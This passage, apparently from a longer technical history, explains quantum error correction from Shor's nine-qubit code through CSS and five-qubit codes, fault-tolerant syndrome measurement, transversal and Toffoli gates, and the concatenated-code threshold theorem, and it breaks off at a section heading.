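Any error on one qubit, whatever its cause, can be written as a sum of four terms, each paired with a state of the environment. The terms are no error, a bit flip, a phase flip and both flips together. This works because any operation on one qubit is a two-by-two matrix, and the four cases are four linearly independent matrices of that size. The environment states need not be distinguishable, and their lengths show how strongly each kind of error is present. For example, |E_phase⟩ is half the difference between the environment state when |0⟩ stays |0⟩ and the one when |1⟩ stays |1⟩, so it vanishes if the environment responds identically in both cases.

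Now suppose the disturbed qubit is one of the nine in Shor's code. Each of the four terms has a different syndrome, so measuring the syndrome leaves only one term. The qubits end up with either no error or complete flips of a known kind, and they are no longer entangled with the environment. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists* gives an example with the three-qubit code in which the error is a superposition of a flip on the first qubit and a flip on the second. The measurement leaves one flip or the other at random, and flipping the indicated qubit back restores the data in either case.

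The same thing happens with a gate that rotates a qubit slightly too far. Suppose a gate over-rotates the first qubit of the three-qubit code by an angle θ, so that |0⟩ becomes cos(θ/2)|0⟩ − i sin(θ/2)|1⟩ and |1⟩ becomes cos(θ/2)|1⟩ − i sin(θ/2)|0⟩. The encoded state is then

cos(θ/2)(a|000⟩ + b|111⟩) − i sin(θ/2)(a|100⟩ + b|011⟩)

The parity checks have two possible results:

- With probability cos²(θ/2), both pairs agree. The state is then exactly a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, and the over-rotation has disappeared.
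- With probability sin²(θ/2), only the first pair differs. The state is then a|100⟩ + b|011⟩, which is a complete flip of the first qubit, and the computer flips it back.

The computer corrects the rotation in both cases without finding out how large θ was, so physicists had been wrong to assume that correcting a small error requires measuring its size.

An over-rotation of a thousandth of a degree per gate ruins an unprotected qubit after 180,000 gates, but does far less harm if the computer checks the code after every gate. Each check has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of finding a flip. Over all 180,000 gates, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 73,000, and the computer would repair it. The amplitudes of the errors no longer add up because each measurement removes the small amplitude before the next gate can increase it.

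A rotation that affects every qubit in the code leaves some error after correction. Steane (1995), in *Multiple Particle Interference and Quantum Error Correction*, calculated this error for the three-qubit phase-flip code. If all three qubits have phase errors of order ε, the error in the corrected data is of order ε³. For example, if each qubit's phase is off by 0.1 radians, correction reduces the error from about 0.1 to about 0.0005. A small continuous error remains in the logical qubit, and codes that correct more errors reduce it further.

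A code deals with the drift in Landauer's argument by making most states invalid. Three qubits have eight basis states, but only combinations of |000⟩ and |111⟩ count as data. A drift in one qubit therefore usually produces an invalid state, just as 4.8 volts is not a standard value of a digital signal. Gottesman notes in *Stabilizer Codes and Quantum Error Correction* (1997) that restandardizing each qubit separately, as a digital computer does with its bits, would destroy the entanglement. Measuring the syndrome restores only the relations between the qubits, and DiVincenzo and Loss call the process "essentially digital".

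Landauer's argument also assumed that the computer stays isolated, but it doesn't during error correction. The computer moves the difference between the damaged state and the correct one into the ancillas. Knill and Laflamme point out that the ancillas then hold all the information about what the environment did, and that the only effective way to reuse them is to dissipate that information by a measurement. A quantum computer therefore has to discard information to correct its errors, as a digital computer does when it restores a signal.

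Landauer was still right that a qubit is analog, and so is the logical qubit. If a faulty operation changes a and b but leaves the state a combination of |000⟩ and |111⟩, the syndrome does not reveal the error. Codes protect the logical qubit because errors on a few separate physical qubits cannot easily cause such a change.

### Codes with seven and five qubits

Nine qubits are more than necessary. Steane, and independently Calderbank and Shor, built shorter codes from better classical ones. The simplest of these stores one logical qubit in seven physical qubits and comes from Hamming's classical code, which has 16 valid strings. Eight of these strings contain an even number of 1s, and the logical 0 is an equal superposition of them:

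|0_L⟩ = (|0000000⟩ + |0001111⟩ + |0110011⟩ + |0111100⟩ + |1010101⟩ + |1011010⟩ + |1100110⟩ + |1101001⟩)/√8

The logical 1 is an equal superposition of the other eight, which are the same strings with every bit reversed.

Every string in both states passes Hamming's three parity checks, so the computer can run the checks with ancillas. If the fifth qubit flips, every string in the superposition gives the result 101, as in the classical code. The result shows which qubit flipped but not which strings are present.

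Phase flips need the same checks after a Hadamard gate on every qubit. This works because Hadamard gates turn a single string v into a superposition of all strings u, with a minus sign whenever u and v have 1s in common at an odd number of positions. For an equal superposition of many strings v, these signs mostly cancel. The only strings u that survive are those that share an even number of 1s with every v. For the eight strings in |0_L⟩, the surviving strings are exactly the 16 valid strings of the Hamming code. The gates therefore produce

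|0_L⟩ → (|0_L⟩ + |1_L⟩)/√2

|1_L⟩ → (|0_L⟩ − |1_L⟩)/√2

Both results again contain only valid Hamming strings. A phase flip on any one qubit now appears as a bit flip, which Hamming's checks locate.

The six checks have 64 possible results, one for each combination of at most one bit flip and at most one phase flip, even if the two errors are on different qubits. Two bit flips cause a failure. If the first and second qubits flip, the checks give the same result as a flip of the third alone. The computer then flips the third, and the three flips turn the logical 0 into the logical 1. If each qubit flips independently with probability 0.001 and correction is perfect, the probability that at least two of the seven qubits flip is about 0.00002.

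Calderbank and Shor (1995), in *Good Quantum Error-Correcting Codes Exist*, and Steane generalized this to a whole family, now called Calderbank–Shor–Steane or CSS codes. The construction needs two classical codes, C₁ and a smaller code C₂ whose strings all belong to C₁. Both must be linear, which means that adding two valid strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another valid string. It then works as follows:

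- Each logical basis state is an equal superposition of the strings in C₂, or of those strings after adding a fixed string from C₁ to all of them.
- All the strings belong to C₁, so the parity checks of C₁ find bit flips.
- After Hadamard gates, all the strings belong to the dual of C₂, the set of strings that share an even number of 1s with every string in C₂. The parity checks of the dual find phase flips.

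If C₁ and the dual of C₂ can each correct t errors, the quantum code can correct any errors on any t qubits. If C₁ encodes k₁ bits and C₂ encodes k₂, the quantum code stores k₁ − k₂ logical qubits. In the seven-qubit code, C₁ is the Hamming code, which encodes four bits. C₂ consists of the eight strings in C₁ that have an even number of 1s, so it encodes three bits, and the quantum code stores one logical qubit.

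Classical coding theory had produced many efficient codes by then, so the construction also showed that quantum codes don't have to be wasteful. Calderbank and Shor proved that long codes exist that correct errors on any t of n qubits and store about

1 − 2H(2t/n)

logical qubits per physical qubit, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). If errors can hit any 1% of the qubits, such a code can store about 0.7 logical qubits in each physical one. The formula reaches zero when errors affect about 5.5% of the qubits. Steane reached the same formula and concluded that redundancy can reduce decoherence exponentially with only a polynomial increase in resources. He remarked that people had commonly thought this impossible for quantum systems.

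The smallest code that corrects any error on one qubit uses five physical qubits. Laflamme and colleagues explain this by counting. Each of n qubits can suffer a bit flip, a phase flip or both, which together with the case of no error makes 3n + 1 possibilities. If the syndrome is to distinguish them all, each needs its own pair of dimensions, one for the logical 0 and one for the logical 1. The n qubits have 2ⁿ dimensions, so

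2(3n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ

To tell all single-qubit errors apart, a four-qubit code would need 26 dimensions, but four qubits have only 16. Five qubits have exactly the 32 dimensions required. This count doesn't cover codes that leave some errors indistinguishable, as the nine-qubit code does with phase flips in the same block, but Knill and Laflamme proved that no four-qubit code of this kind works either.

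Laflamme and colleagues found their code partly by a computer search. Its logical states need both plus and minus signs, and unlike the seven-qubit code, it does not come from a classical linear code. Running the encoding circuit backwards also detects errors. This returns the data qubit and four others, and measuring those four gives one of 16 results, one for no error and one for each of the 15 possible single-qubit errors. Because no results are left over, errors on two qubits give the same result as an error on one, and the repair damages the data.

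### Which errors a code can correct

Knill and Laflamme found a general test for whether a code can correct a given set of errors. Let P be the projection onto the code's valid states, which leaves those states unchanged and removes everything else. Let E_a and E_b be any two errors in the set, with "no error" included as one of them. A perfect recovery exists if and only if

P E_a† E_b P = c_ab P

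for every pair of errors. The symbol † marks the conjugate transpose, which for a flip simply undoes it. The number c_ab may depend on the two errors but not on the data. (The subscripts only label the errors and have nothing to do with the amplitudes a and b.)

The equation requires that if we apply one error to any valid state, undo the other, and keep only the part that is still valid, we get the original state times a number. In the three-qubit bit-flip code, flipping the first qubit and then "undoing" a flip of the second gives a|110⟩ + b|001⟩. No part of this is valid, so the number is 0 and the condition holds for this pair of errors. If one error is a phase flip of the first qubit and the other is no error, the result is a|000⟩ − b|111⟩. This is a valid state but not a multiple of the original, so the code cannot correct phase flips.

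*Rethinking Quantum Circuits* (2026) explains the condition physically, in terms of the information that reaches the environment. The environment may carry information about which error occurred, but none about the logical qubit's amplitudes. If its state depended on whether the logical qubit was 0 or 1, the data would be entangled with the environment, and no operation on the computer alone could undo that. The three-qubit bit-flip code has this weakness. A stray photon that records whether the first qubit is 0 or 1 also records the value of the logical qubit, and the effect on the computer is a random phase flip. DiVincenzo and Loss show that a three-qubit code that hides the logical 0 and 1 from anyone measuring a single qubit still reveals whether the data is |0_L⟩ + |1_L⟩ or |0_L⟩ − |1_L⟩. A full code must be entangled in a way that hides the data in every basis, as the nine-, seven-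 and five-qubit codes do for any single qubit.

Knill and Laflamme's proof also shows how to recover the data. If the condition holds, the state after an error always separates into two parts, one with the original data and the other with the whole effect of the environment. The computer measures the second part, called the syndrome, and then applies an operation that depends on the result.

If the condition holds for a finite list of errors, the same recovery works for every combination of them, as *Decoherence and Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Computing and Communications* (2022) emphasizes. This is why correcting bit flips, phase flips and the two together is enough to correct all one-qubit errors. The condition also allows c_ab to be nonzero when the two errors differ. In the nine-qubit code, phase flips on the first and second qubits have the same effect, so c_ab is 1 for that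 pair. Knill and Laflamme note that classical codes have nothing comparable.

The condition is laborious to check directly for large codes, because their logical states can have a huge number of terms. Stabilizer codes, which Gottesman set out in his thesis, are instead defined by a short list of checks. All the codes described here are stabilizer codes. X stands for a bit flip, Z for a phase flip and I for no operation on a qubit. Each check is a product of these, such as ZZI, which compares the first two qubits of the three-qubit code, and its result is +1 or −1. The code consists of all states for which every check gives +1. For the checks to be measurable together, any two of them must have an X opposite a Z at an even number of positions. An error changes the result of a check if the two have an X opposite a Z at an odd number of positions, and the pattern of changed results is the syndrome.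 A code that stores k logical qubits in n physical ones needs n − k independent checks, so the nine-, seven- and five-qubit codes have eight, six and four. One version of the five-qubit code has the checks XZZXI, IXZZX, XIXZZ and ZXIXZ.

### What the codes assumed

All of these results assume that the computer encodes the data, measures the syndrome and makes the repair without error. Under this assumption, research showed that randomly chosen codes could preserve stored data almost perfectly if the probability of error per qubit was below about 19%. Preskill calls this figure "quite misleading", because encoding and recovery are complicated quantum computations and will have errors of their own.

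The simplest circuit for the seven-qubit code uses four controlled-NOT gates for each of its six checks, or 24 in total. If each gate fails with probability 0.1%, at least one fails in about 2.4% of correction rounds. That is more than a thousand times the chance that two of the seven qubits flip, which is about 0.002% if each qubit has the same error rate. Not every faulty gate ruins the data, but one that gives a false syndrome can make the computer apply a correction to a healthy qubit, and one that spreads an error to two data qubits can leave more errors than the code can correct. Steane stated that he was assuming correction adds no more errors than it removes, and he called meeting this requirement a severe technological challenge.

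The codes also protected qubits only during storage and transmission. To calculate with the data, a computer would have had to decode it, apply a gate and encode it again. The qubits would have been unprotected during every gate, so the gates would still have needed an accuracy of about one part in N, where N is the total number of steps.

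## How to compute with faulty correction circuits

Quantum codes left two problems unsolved. Correction circuits make their own errors, as Haroche and Raimond objected, and decoding the data for each gate leaves it unprotected. *Towards Robust Quantum Computation* notes that the existence of codes therefore does not guarantee a net reduction of errors. Shor circulated an answer to both problems in May 1996, before Haroche and Raimond's article appeared in August. He thanked Landauer and Unruh for their skepticism, which had partly motivated the work.

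Shor designed every circuit so that a single fault causes at most one error in each block, the group of physical qubits that stores one logical qubit. Gottesman later made this the definition of a fault-tolerant operation. The next round of correction removes a single error in a block, so the computer loses data only if two faults occur close together. If each gate fails with probability ε, the chance of losing data is therefore proportional to ε² instead of ε.

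### How one fault spreads

If a bit flip hits the control of a controlled-NOT gate just before the gate acts, the gate flips the target when it shouldn't, or fails to flip it when it should, so both qubits end up with a bit-flip error. Errors spread this way in ordinary computers too.

Phase flips spread in the opposite direction. Suppose the control is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the target is |+⟩. Swapping |0⟩ and |1⟩ leaves |+⟩ unchanged, so the gate has no effect. Now suppose a phase flip has turned the target into |−⟩. Swapping |0⟩ and |1⟩ turns |−⟩ into −|−⟩, and the gate does this only where the control is |1⟩. The result is

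(a|0⟩ − b|1⟩)|−⟩

The control now has a phase flip too, although the gate is supposed to change only its target.

The simplest correction circuit is dangerous because each ancilla is the target of several gates, through which a phase flip on the ancilla can spread to the data. In the seven-qubit code, one check finds the parity of qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 with four controlled-NOT gates onto one ancilla. If the ancilla's phase flips after the second gate, the remaining two gates pass the error on to qubits 6 and 7. The code can correct only one phase flip, and these two give the same syndrome in the next round as a phase flip on qubit 1 alone. The computer therefore flips the phase of qubit 1. Together, the three phase flips reverse the sign between the logical 0 and the logical 1, which ruins the data.

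The effect of a phase flip on the ancilla depends on when it happens. A flip before the first gate spreads to all four qubits, which has no effect on valid states. A flip after the first gate spreads to three qubits, which has the same effect as one phase flip on qubit 4. A flip after the third gate reaches only qubit 7. But each of the code's six checks has one moment, between the second and third gates, when an ancilla error ruins the data. If that error happens with probability 0.1% in each check, the computer loses the data in about 0.6% of rounds, which is worse than an unprotected qubit with an error probability of 0.1%.

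### Measuring the syndrome safely

Preskill summarized Shor's remedies in five "laws". The first is "Don't use the same bit twice." Under this law, each check of the seven-qubit code uses four ancillas instead of one, and each ancilla is the target of only one gate. A phase flip on an ancilla can then spread to only one data qubit.

The four ancillas cannot start in |0⟩, because they would end up with the individual values of the four data qubits. If the computer measured them and got 0011, for example, the data would become a|0110011⟩ + b|1000011⟩. This state still contains a and b, but it is no longer the superposition of many strings that the code needs to detect phase flips. Preskill's second law is therefore to copy the errors, not the data.

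Shor's solution is to prepare the ancillas in an equal superposition of all four-bit strings with an even number of 1s:

(|0000⟩ + |0011⟩ + |0101⟩ + |0110⟩ + |1001⟩ + |1010⟩ + |1100⟩ + |1111⟩)/√8

The gates add the values of the data qubits to these strings, bit by bit. If the four data qubits contain an even number of 1s, the addition only rearranges the eight strings, so the ancillas end in the state they started in. If the number is odd, they end in a superposition of the eight odd strings. Measuring them gives a string that is random except for its parity, which is the result of the check.

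To make this state, the computer first prepares a cat state,

(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2

and applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit. The name refers to Schrödinger's cat, and Shor chose it because such states are among the most unstable. A single fault during the preparation can produce (|0011⟩ + |1100⟩)/√2, which has two bit flips. The Hadamard gates turn these into phase flips, which would then spread to two data qubits. The computer therefore compares pairs of qubits in the cat state before using it, with the help of another ancilla. If a pair disagrees, it discards the cat state and makes a new one. It can afford to do this because the cat state does not contain any data.

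The comparison does not detect a wrong sign between |0000⟩ and |1111⟩. If the sign is wrong, the Hadamard gates produce the odd strings instead of the even ones, and the check gives the wrong result. This does not damage the data directly, but the computer might then "correct" a qubit that has no error. The computer therefore repeats the measurement before acting on it, which is possible because measuring the syndrome leaves the logical qubit undisturbed. For the seven-qubit code, Preskill accepts a syndrome that comes up twice in a row. For a computation of t steps, Shor required a number of identical results proportional to log t.

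Measuring the whole syndrome once takes 24 ancillas and 24 controlled-NOT gates, not counting the gates that prepare and check the cat states. Steane found a method that needs only 14 of each, but its ancilla states are harder to prepare.

Preskill roughly estimated whether Shor's method adds more errors than it removes, assuming that only controlled-NOT gates fail and that the ancillas start in perfect condition. Each type of syndrome takes 12 gates, so a measurement goes wrong with probability of about 12ε. The chance of two faults before two results agree is about 5 × (12ε)², and doubling this to cover both bit flips and phase flips gives

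1,440ε²

With ε = 0.1%, a round of correction fails about 0.14% of the time, which is more often than a single gate. With ε = 0.01%, it fails about 0.0014% of the time, about a seventh as often as a single gate. As in von Neumann's classical circuits, whether correction helps depends on how good the gates are.

### Gates on encoded data

A computation begins with logical qubits in a known state, usually the logical 0, so it doesn't need to encode an unknown qubit. The computer can check the known state and discard it if the check fails, as it does with cat states. Encoding an unknown qubit is riskier, because a single fault can spoil the result and the computer has nothing to check it against.

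To calculate without decoding, Shor used what researchers now call transversal gates, in which qubit i of one block interacts only with qubit i of another block. For example, the logical controlled-NOT gate between two seven-qubit blocks consists of seven ordinary controlled-NOT gates, one for each pair of matching qubits.

This works because every string in the logical 0 has an even number of 1s and every string in the logical 1 has an odd number. The seven gates add each string in the control block to each string in the target block. Adding an even Hamming string to all eight strings of a logical state only rearranges them, so a control block in the logical 0 leaves the target block unchanged. Adding an odd Hamming string turns the eight even strings into the eight odd ones and vice versa, so a control block in the logical 1 flips the target block.

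If one of the seven gates fails, it damages at most one qubit in each block. An existing error can spread to the other block, but only to the matching qubit. Each block then has one error, and the code corrects both.

Several other logical gates work in the same way:

- A NOT gate on each of the seven qubits turns even strings into odd ones, so it acts as a logical NOT.
- A Hadamard gate on each qubit acts as a logical Hadamard gate.
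- The phase gate S, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i, needs a small adjustment. Strings in the logical 0 have zero or four 1s, so applying S to every qubit multiplies them by 1. Strings in the logical 1 have three or seven 1s, so they pick up a factor of −i. To get a logical S, the computer therefore applies the inverse of S to every qubit.

### Why these gates are not enough

All of these gates belong to the Clifford group, the set of operations that turn any combination of bit flips and phase flips into another such combination. According to *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault Tolerance* (2021), the controlled-NOT, Hadamard and S gates generate the whole group. A quantum computer with only these gates can create huge entangled states, but it cannot outperform a classical computer by much, because a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit of Clifford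 gates that starts with every qubit in |0⟩. This result is the Gottesman–Knill theorem, which *On Classical Simulation of Quantum Circuits Composed of Clifford Gates* (2024) traces to Gottesman's 1997 thesis, where he credited it to Knill.

The simulation uses the same bookkeeping as stabilizer codes. The classical computer describes the state of n qubits by n checks whose results are all +1. Each check is a sign and a row of n letters, each of which is I, X, Z or Y (a bit flip and a phase flip together). A check takes 2n + 1 bits, so 300 qubits need about 180,000 bits, whereas recording all 2ⁿ amplitudes would mean storing about 10⁹⁰ numbers. Each gate changes the letters by a simple rule. For instance, a Hadamard gate swaps X and Z, and a controlled-NOT gate copies X from control to target and Z from target to control, just as it spreads errors.

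Clifford gates also cannot do ordinary arithmetic. Controlled-NOT and NOT gates can only add bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. Multiplying numbers, which factoring requires, also needs the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both are 1. The Toffoli gate computes this by flipping a third qubit if the first two are both 1. Shor showed that quarter-turn rotations, which are Clifford gates, and Toffoli gates are together enough for any quantum computation.

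Eastin and Knill proved in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets* (2008) that no code able to detect an arbitrary error on one qubit has transversal gates sufficient for every computation. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives the intuition. If a code allowed a continuous range of transversal gates, some of them would differ by only a tiny rotation of each qubit. But the code detects tiny rotations of separate qubits as errors, so they cannot also be valid operations on the data.

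The Eastin–Knill theorem applies only to unitary gates, which are reversible and involve no measurement. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) describes measuring logical qubits as an easy way around it. For example, some 15-qubit codes have a transversal gate outside the Clifford group but no transversal Hadamard gate, so the computer performs the Hadamard by preparing and measuring an extra block. Shor had used measurement in a similar way twelve years before the theorem.

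### A Toffoli gate from a prepared state

Shor's idea was to put the difficult part of the gate into an ancilla state that the computer prepares in advance. In his recollections, he writes that he first tried this for a rotation by a third of a turn. Each attempt would have rotated the qubit in the right or the wrong direction with equal probability, so the computer would have needed two attempts on average. He could not find a way to prepare the ancilla state, but a similar construction worked for the Toffoli gate. It uses three ancilla blocks in the logical state

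|A⟩ = (|000⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩)/2

In each term, the third value is the AND of the first two, so the state contains every case of the AND operation.

Let the three data blocks have logical values x, y and z. The computer should change z to z + xy, where xy is the AND of x and y and 1 + 1 = 0 as before. If the ancilla blocks have values u, v and uv, the procedure is as follows:

1. Apply a logical controlled-NOT gate from the first ancilla block to the first data block and another from the second ancilla block to the second data block. Those data blocks now have the values x + u and y + v.
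2. Measure these two data blocks. The results are random whatever x and y are, so they reveal nothing about the data.
3. If both results are 0, then u = x and v = y, and the ancilla blocks already have the values x, y and xy. If the results are 0 and 1, they have the values x, y + 1 and xy + x. A controlled-NOT gate from the first block to the third and a NOT gate on the second then give x, y and xy. Similar repairs work for the other two results.
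4. Apply a controlled-NOT gate from the remaining data block to the third ancilla block, which gives it the value xy + z. Then apply a Hadamard gate to that data block and measure it. If the result is 0, the gate is complete. If it is 1, every term with z = 1 has the wrong sign, and Clifford gates on the three ancilla blocks restore it.

The ancilla blocks now contain the data, and the computer can reuse the original blocks. Every gate in the procedure is transversal. The measurements tolerate one wrong bit per block, because the computer reads all seven qubits, corrects the error with Hamming's classical code, and takes the parity of the corrected string as the logical value.

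The remaining task is to prepare |A⟩. Let |B⟩ be the same state with the third logical qubit flipped. An equal superposition of |A⟩ and |B⟩ is three separate logical qubits, each in the state |+⟩, which is easy to prepare. The computer then has to measure which of the two states it has, without revealing anything else.

It does this with a checked cat state of seven qubits. For each position i, it applies a gate to the i-th qubit of the cat state and the i-th qubits of the three blocks. When the cat qubit is 1, the gate reverses the sign of the state if either the first two block qubits are both 1 or the third is 1, but not both. Two Hamming strings have 1s in common at an odd number of positions only if both strings have an odd number of 1s. The seven signs therefore multiply to +1 for |A⟩ and −1 for |B⟩, and their product appears as the relative sign between the two halves of the cat state.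 Measuring that sign leaves the blocks in |A⟩ or |B⟩. If the result is |B⟩, a logical NOT gate on the third block turns it into |A⟩.

A fault in the cat state can make the measurement wrong, so the computer repeats it with new cat states. This step uses Toffoli-type gates on the physical qubits, but each gate acts on only one qubit per block, and no data is at risk until the preparation has succeeded.

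### Building every gate from a finite set

Any fault-tolerant scheme can perform only a discrete set of gates. As Preskill observes, if the available logical gates formed a continuous range, nothing could stop the computer from applying a slightly wrong one. Landauer had made a similar point about analog signals. But quantum algorithms need rotations by many different angles. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, uses rotations of π/2ᵏ for many values of k.

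The computer can approximate any rotation with a sequence of gates from the finite set, but the sequence has to be short. Preskill describes a circuit that changes a qubit's phase by a fixed angle whose cosine is 3/5. Repeating the circuit can approximate any angle as closely as desired, because the fixed angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Reaching an accuracy of δ this way takes about 1/δ repetitions, or ten billion for an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰.

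The Solovay–Kitaev theorem guarantees much shorter sequences. Suppose that a finite set of one-qubit gates includes the inverse of each gate and that its products come arbitrarily close to every one-qubit gate. The theorem then says that the number of gates needed to approximate any one-qubit gate to within δ is at most of order

(log 1/δ)ᶜ

for a constant c. Dawson and Nielsen, in *The Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, give an efficient classical method for finding the sequence, with c of about 3.97. According to *Efficient Fault-Tolerant Single Qubit Gate Approximation And Universal Quantum Computation* (2024), Greg Kuperberg has since proved the result for any c above 1.44042. If the constant factor is one and the logarithm is natural, an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 260,000 gates with the larger exponent and about 90 with the smaller.

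Errors from separate approximations add up at most linearly, so keeping the total error of an N-gate circuit within δ requires each gate to be accurate to about δ/N. The circuit then needs on the order of N(log N/δ)ᶜ gates, according to *Notes on Quantum Computation and Information* (2023). A finite set of one-qubit gates, together with controlled-NOT gates, is therefore enough for any quantum algorithm, with a modest increase in the number of gates.

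### How good the gates still had to be

Shor proved that for any quantum computation with t gates, there is a fault-tolerant circuit of polynomial size that tolerates an error rate per gate of order

1/(log t)ᶜ

for a constant c, which is 4 in his construction, compared with 1/t before. He assumed that only gates cause errors and that qubits are safe while they wait.

The fourth power comes from the size of the correction circuits. To keep the chance of failure small over t steps, the code has to correct about log t errors in a block. The only suitable codes Shor knew that a classical computer could decode quickly have blocks of about (log t)² qubits. Measuring the syndrome once takes about (log t)³ gates, and repeating the measurement log t times brings the total to about (log t)⁴. The error rate has to be low enough that, on average, fewer than one error occurs during these gates.

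The table compares the two requirements, using natural logarithms and setting every constant factor to one. The numbers are illustrative because Shor calculated only how the requirement grows. For example, using base 2 logarithms would make his requirement about four times stricter.

| Gates in the computation | Error per gate without correction | Error per gate with Shor's method |
|---|---|---|
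| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

For a computation of a billion gates, the tolerable error rate per gate rises from one in a billion to about one in 200,000. Making the computation a thousand times longer used to require gates a thousand times better, but now requires gates only about three times better.

The same result gives the length of computation that a given machine can manage. With an error rate of ε, it can perform on the order of

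exp(k·ε^(−1/4))

gates, where k is a constant. If k is one, this is about 5 × 10¹³ gates at an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and about 5 × 10⁷ at 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴ it is only about 22,000, hardly more than the 10,000 or so that a machine without correction could perform.

Any particular machine therefore still had a limit, and using a larger code could not remove it. Preskill explains this with a simple model. If a code corrects m errors and its syndrome takes about m⁴ steps to measure, the chance that more than m errors accumulate in the meantime is about

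(m⁴ε)^(m+1)

Increasing m, the number of errors the code can correct, at first makes failure less likely, because more errors have to coincide. But measuring the errors also takes longer, and once m⁴ε approaches one, where ε is the error rate, errors arrive faster than the computer can find them. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, the best choice is a code that corrects five or six errors, and a larger code fails more often.

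The hardware still had to improve as computations grew, although very slowly. Von Neumann's classical machines did not have this limit, and Shor had wanted to prove the same for quantum computers. He wrote in 1996 that tolerating an error rate above about 1/log t might take substantially different techniques. Later that year, Knill, Laflamme and Zurek were among those who showed that concatenated codes could tolerate a constant error rate.

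## The threshold theorem and its proofs

With Shor's method, the hardware had to improve as computations grew, because a code that corrects more errors also takes longer to check. Concatenation avoids this by encoding each logical qubit in a small code, encoding each qubit of that code in the same small code, and repeating this for as many levels as the computation needs. Every level uses circuits of the same fixed size, so checking never gets slower relative to the errors it has to detect.

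### The statement

Any point in a circuit where something can go wrong is a location. It can be a gate, the preparation or measurement of a qubit, or one time step in which a qubit waits. Suppose that every location fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that p is below a fixed threshold p_th. Then for any circuit with N locations and any permitted error δ, there is a noisy circuit whose output probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most δ in total. The number of locations it needs is at most of order

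N (log(N/δ))ᶜ

where the constant c depends on the code and not on the computation. The running time grows by a similar factor. Computer scientists call such a cost polylogarithmic, because the extra factor is a power of a logarithm. The threshold depends on neither N nor δ, so hardware of one fixed quality is enough for a computation of any length.

Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill proved a theorem close to this one in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*. There, faults occur at random, but each fault can affect the qubits at its location in any way, including the most harmful one.

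The theorem also needs some conditions that have nothing to do with the error rate:

- The computer must be able to act on many qubits at once. If it corrected its blocks one after another, the waiting blocks would collect errors faster than it could reach them.
- It needs a supply of fresh qubits throughout the computation, because the ancillas take up the effects of the noise. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error Rate*, note that without fresh qubits the circuit would have to grow exponentially.
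- The input must be a known state. If it includes an unknown qubit, the risk of encoding it keeps the error from falling below the order of p.
- The ordinary computer that processes the measurements must be reliable, or the final answer must stay in a classical code. Otherwise the last faulty gate limits the accuracy, as it did in von Neumann's triplicated circuits.

### The recursion

Take the seven-qubit code with fault-tolerant circuits. A logical gate and the corrections around it fail only if at least two of their locations fail. Any two particular locations both fail with probability p². If the circuit contains C pairs of locations, the probability of failure is therefore at most

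p₁ = Cp²

The code helps if this is smaller than p, which means that p must be below 1/C.

At the second level, the computer runs the same circuits on logical qubits instead of physical ones. Their gates fail with probability p₁, so the second-level gates fail with probability p₂ = Cp₁², and so on. Multiplying both sides by C shows the pattern. Each level squares the quantity Cp, so after k levels it has become (Cp) to the power 2ᵏ. With p_th = 1/C, this gives

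p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2ᵏ)

The exponent doubles with every level. The table shows the result for three physical error rates when C = 10,000, which makes the threshold 10⁻⁴.

| Levels | Data qubits per logical qubit | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
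| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻² |

At a physical error rate of 10⁻⁵, an unprotected machine can perform about 100,000 operations before an error is likely. With three levels and 343 data qubits per logical qubit, it can perform 10¹⁰ operations with a total chance of failure of about 1%. A machine at half the threshold needs five levels and 16,807 data qubits per logical qubit to do the same. At twice the threshold, each level raises the error rate, because the additional circuits cause more errors than they remove.

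### The number of levels and the cost

To keep the total failure probability of N operations below δ, each operation has to fail with probability at most δ/N. Setting p_k equal to δ/N and solving for the exponent gives

2ᵏ = log(N p_th/δ) / log(p_th/p)

The number of levels k therefore grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of N. For 10¹⁰ operations, a 1% chance of failure and p = 10⁻⁵, the right-hand side is 8, so three levels are enough. For 10¹⁸ operations it is 16, so a computation 100 million times longer needs one more level, which means seven times as many data qubits.

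The polylogarithmic overhead follows from this. If each level replaces one operation with ℓ operations, k levels replace it with ℓᵏ = (2ᵏ)^(log₂ ℓ). Since 2ᵏ is proportional to the logarithm of N/δ, the overhead per operation is a power of that logarithm. For data qubits alone, the power is log₂ 7, or about 2.8.

The power is much higher for gates and ancillas. In *Resilient Quantum Computation*, Knill, Laflamme and Zurek put it at about 10 for their circuits, which they called "quite daunting in practice". At a power of 10, each level multiplies the resources by about a thousand, so three levels multiply them by about a billion.

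Preskill estimated what a quantum computer would need to factor a 130-digit number (about 430 bits), a task that took the fastest classical machines a few months in the mid-1990s. It would need about 2,150 logical qubits and three billion Toffoli gates, each gate with an error rate below about 10⁻⁹. The error rate for idle qubits would have to be a thousand times lower. If the physical error rates were about 10⁻⁶, three levels of the seven-qubit code would be enough, and the whole machine would have around a million qubits.

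A computer using a three-level concatenated code corrects groups of seven qubits most often, groups of 49 less often, and groups of 343 least often. It corrects most errors at the lowest level, before they can combine with others. Even if faults fall in the worst possible places, it takes at least eight to ruin a three-level block.

### From the recursion to a proof

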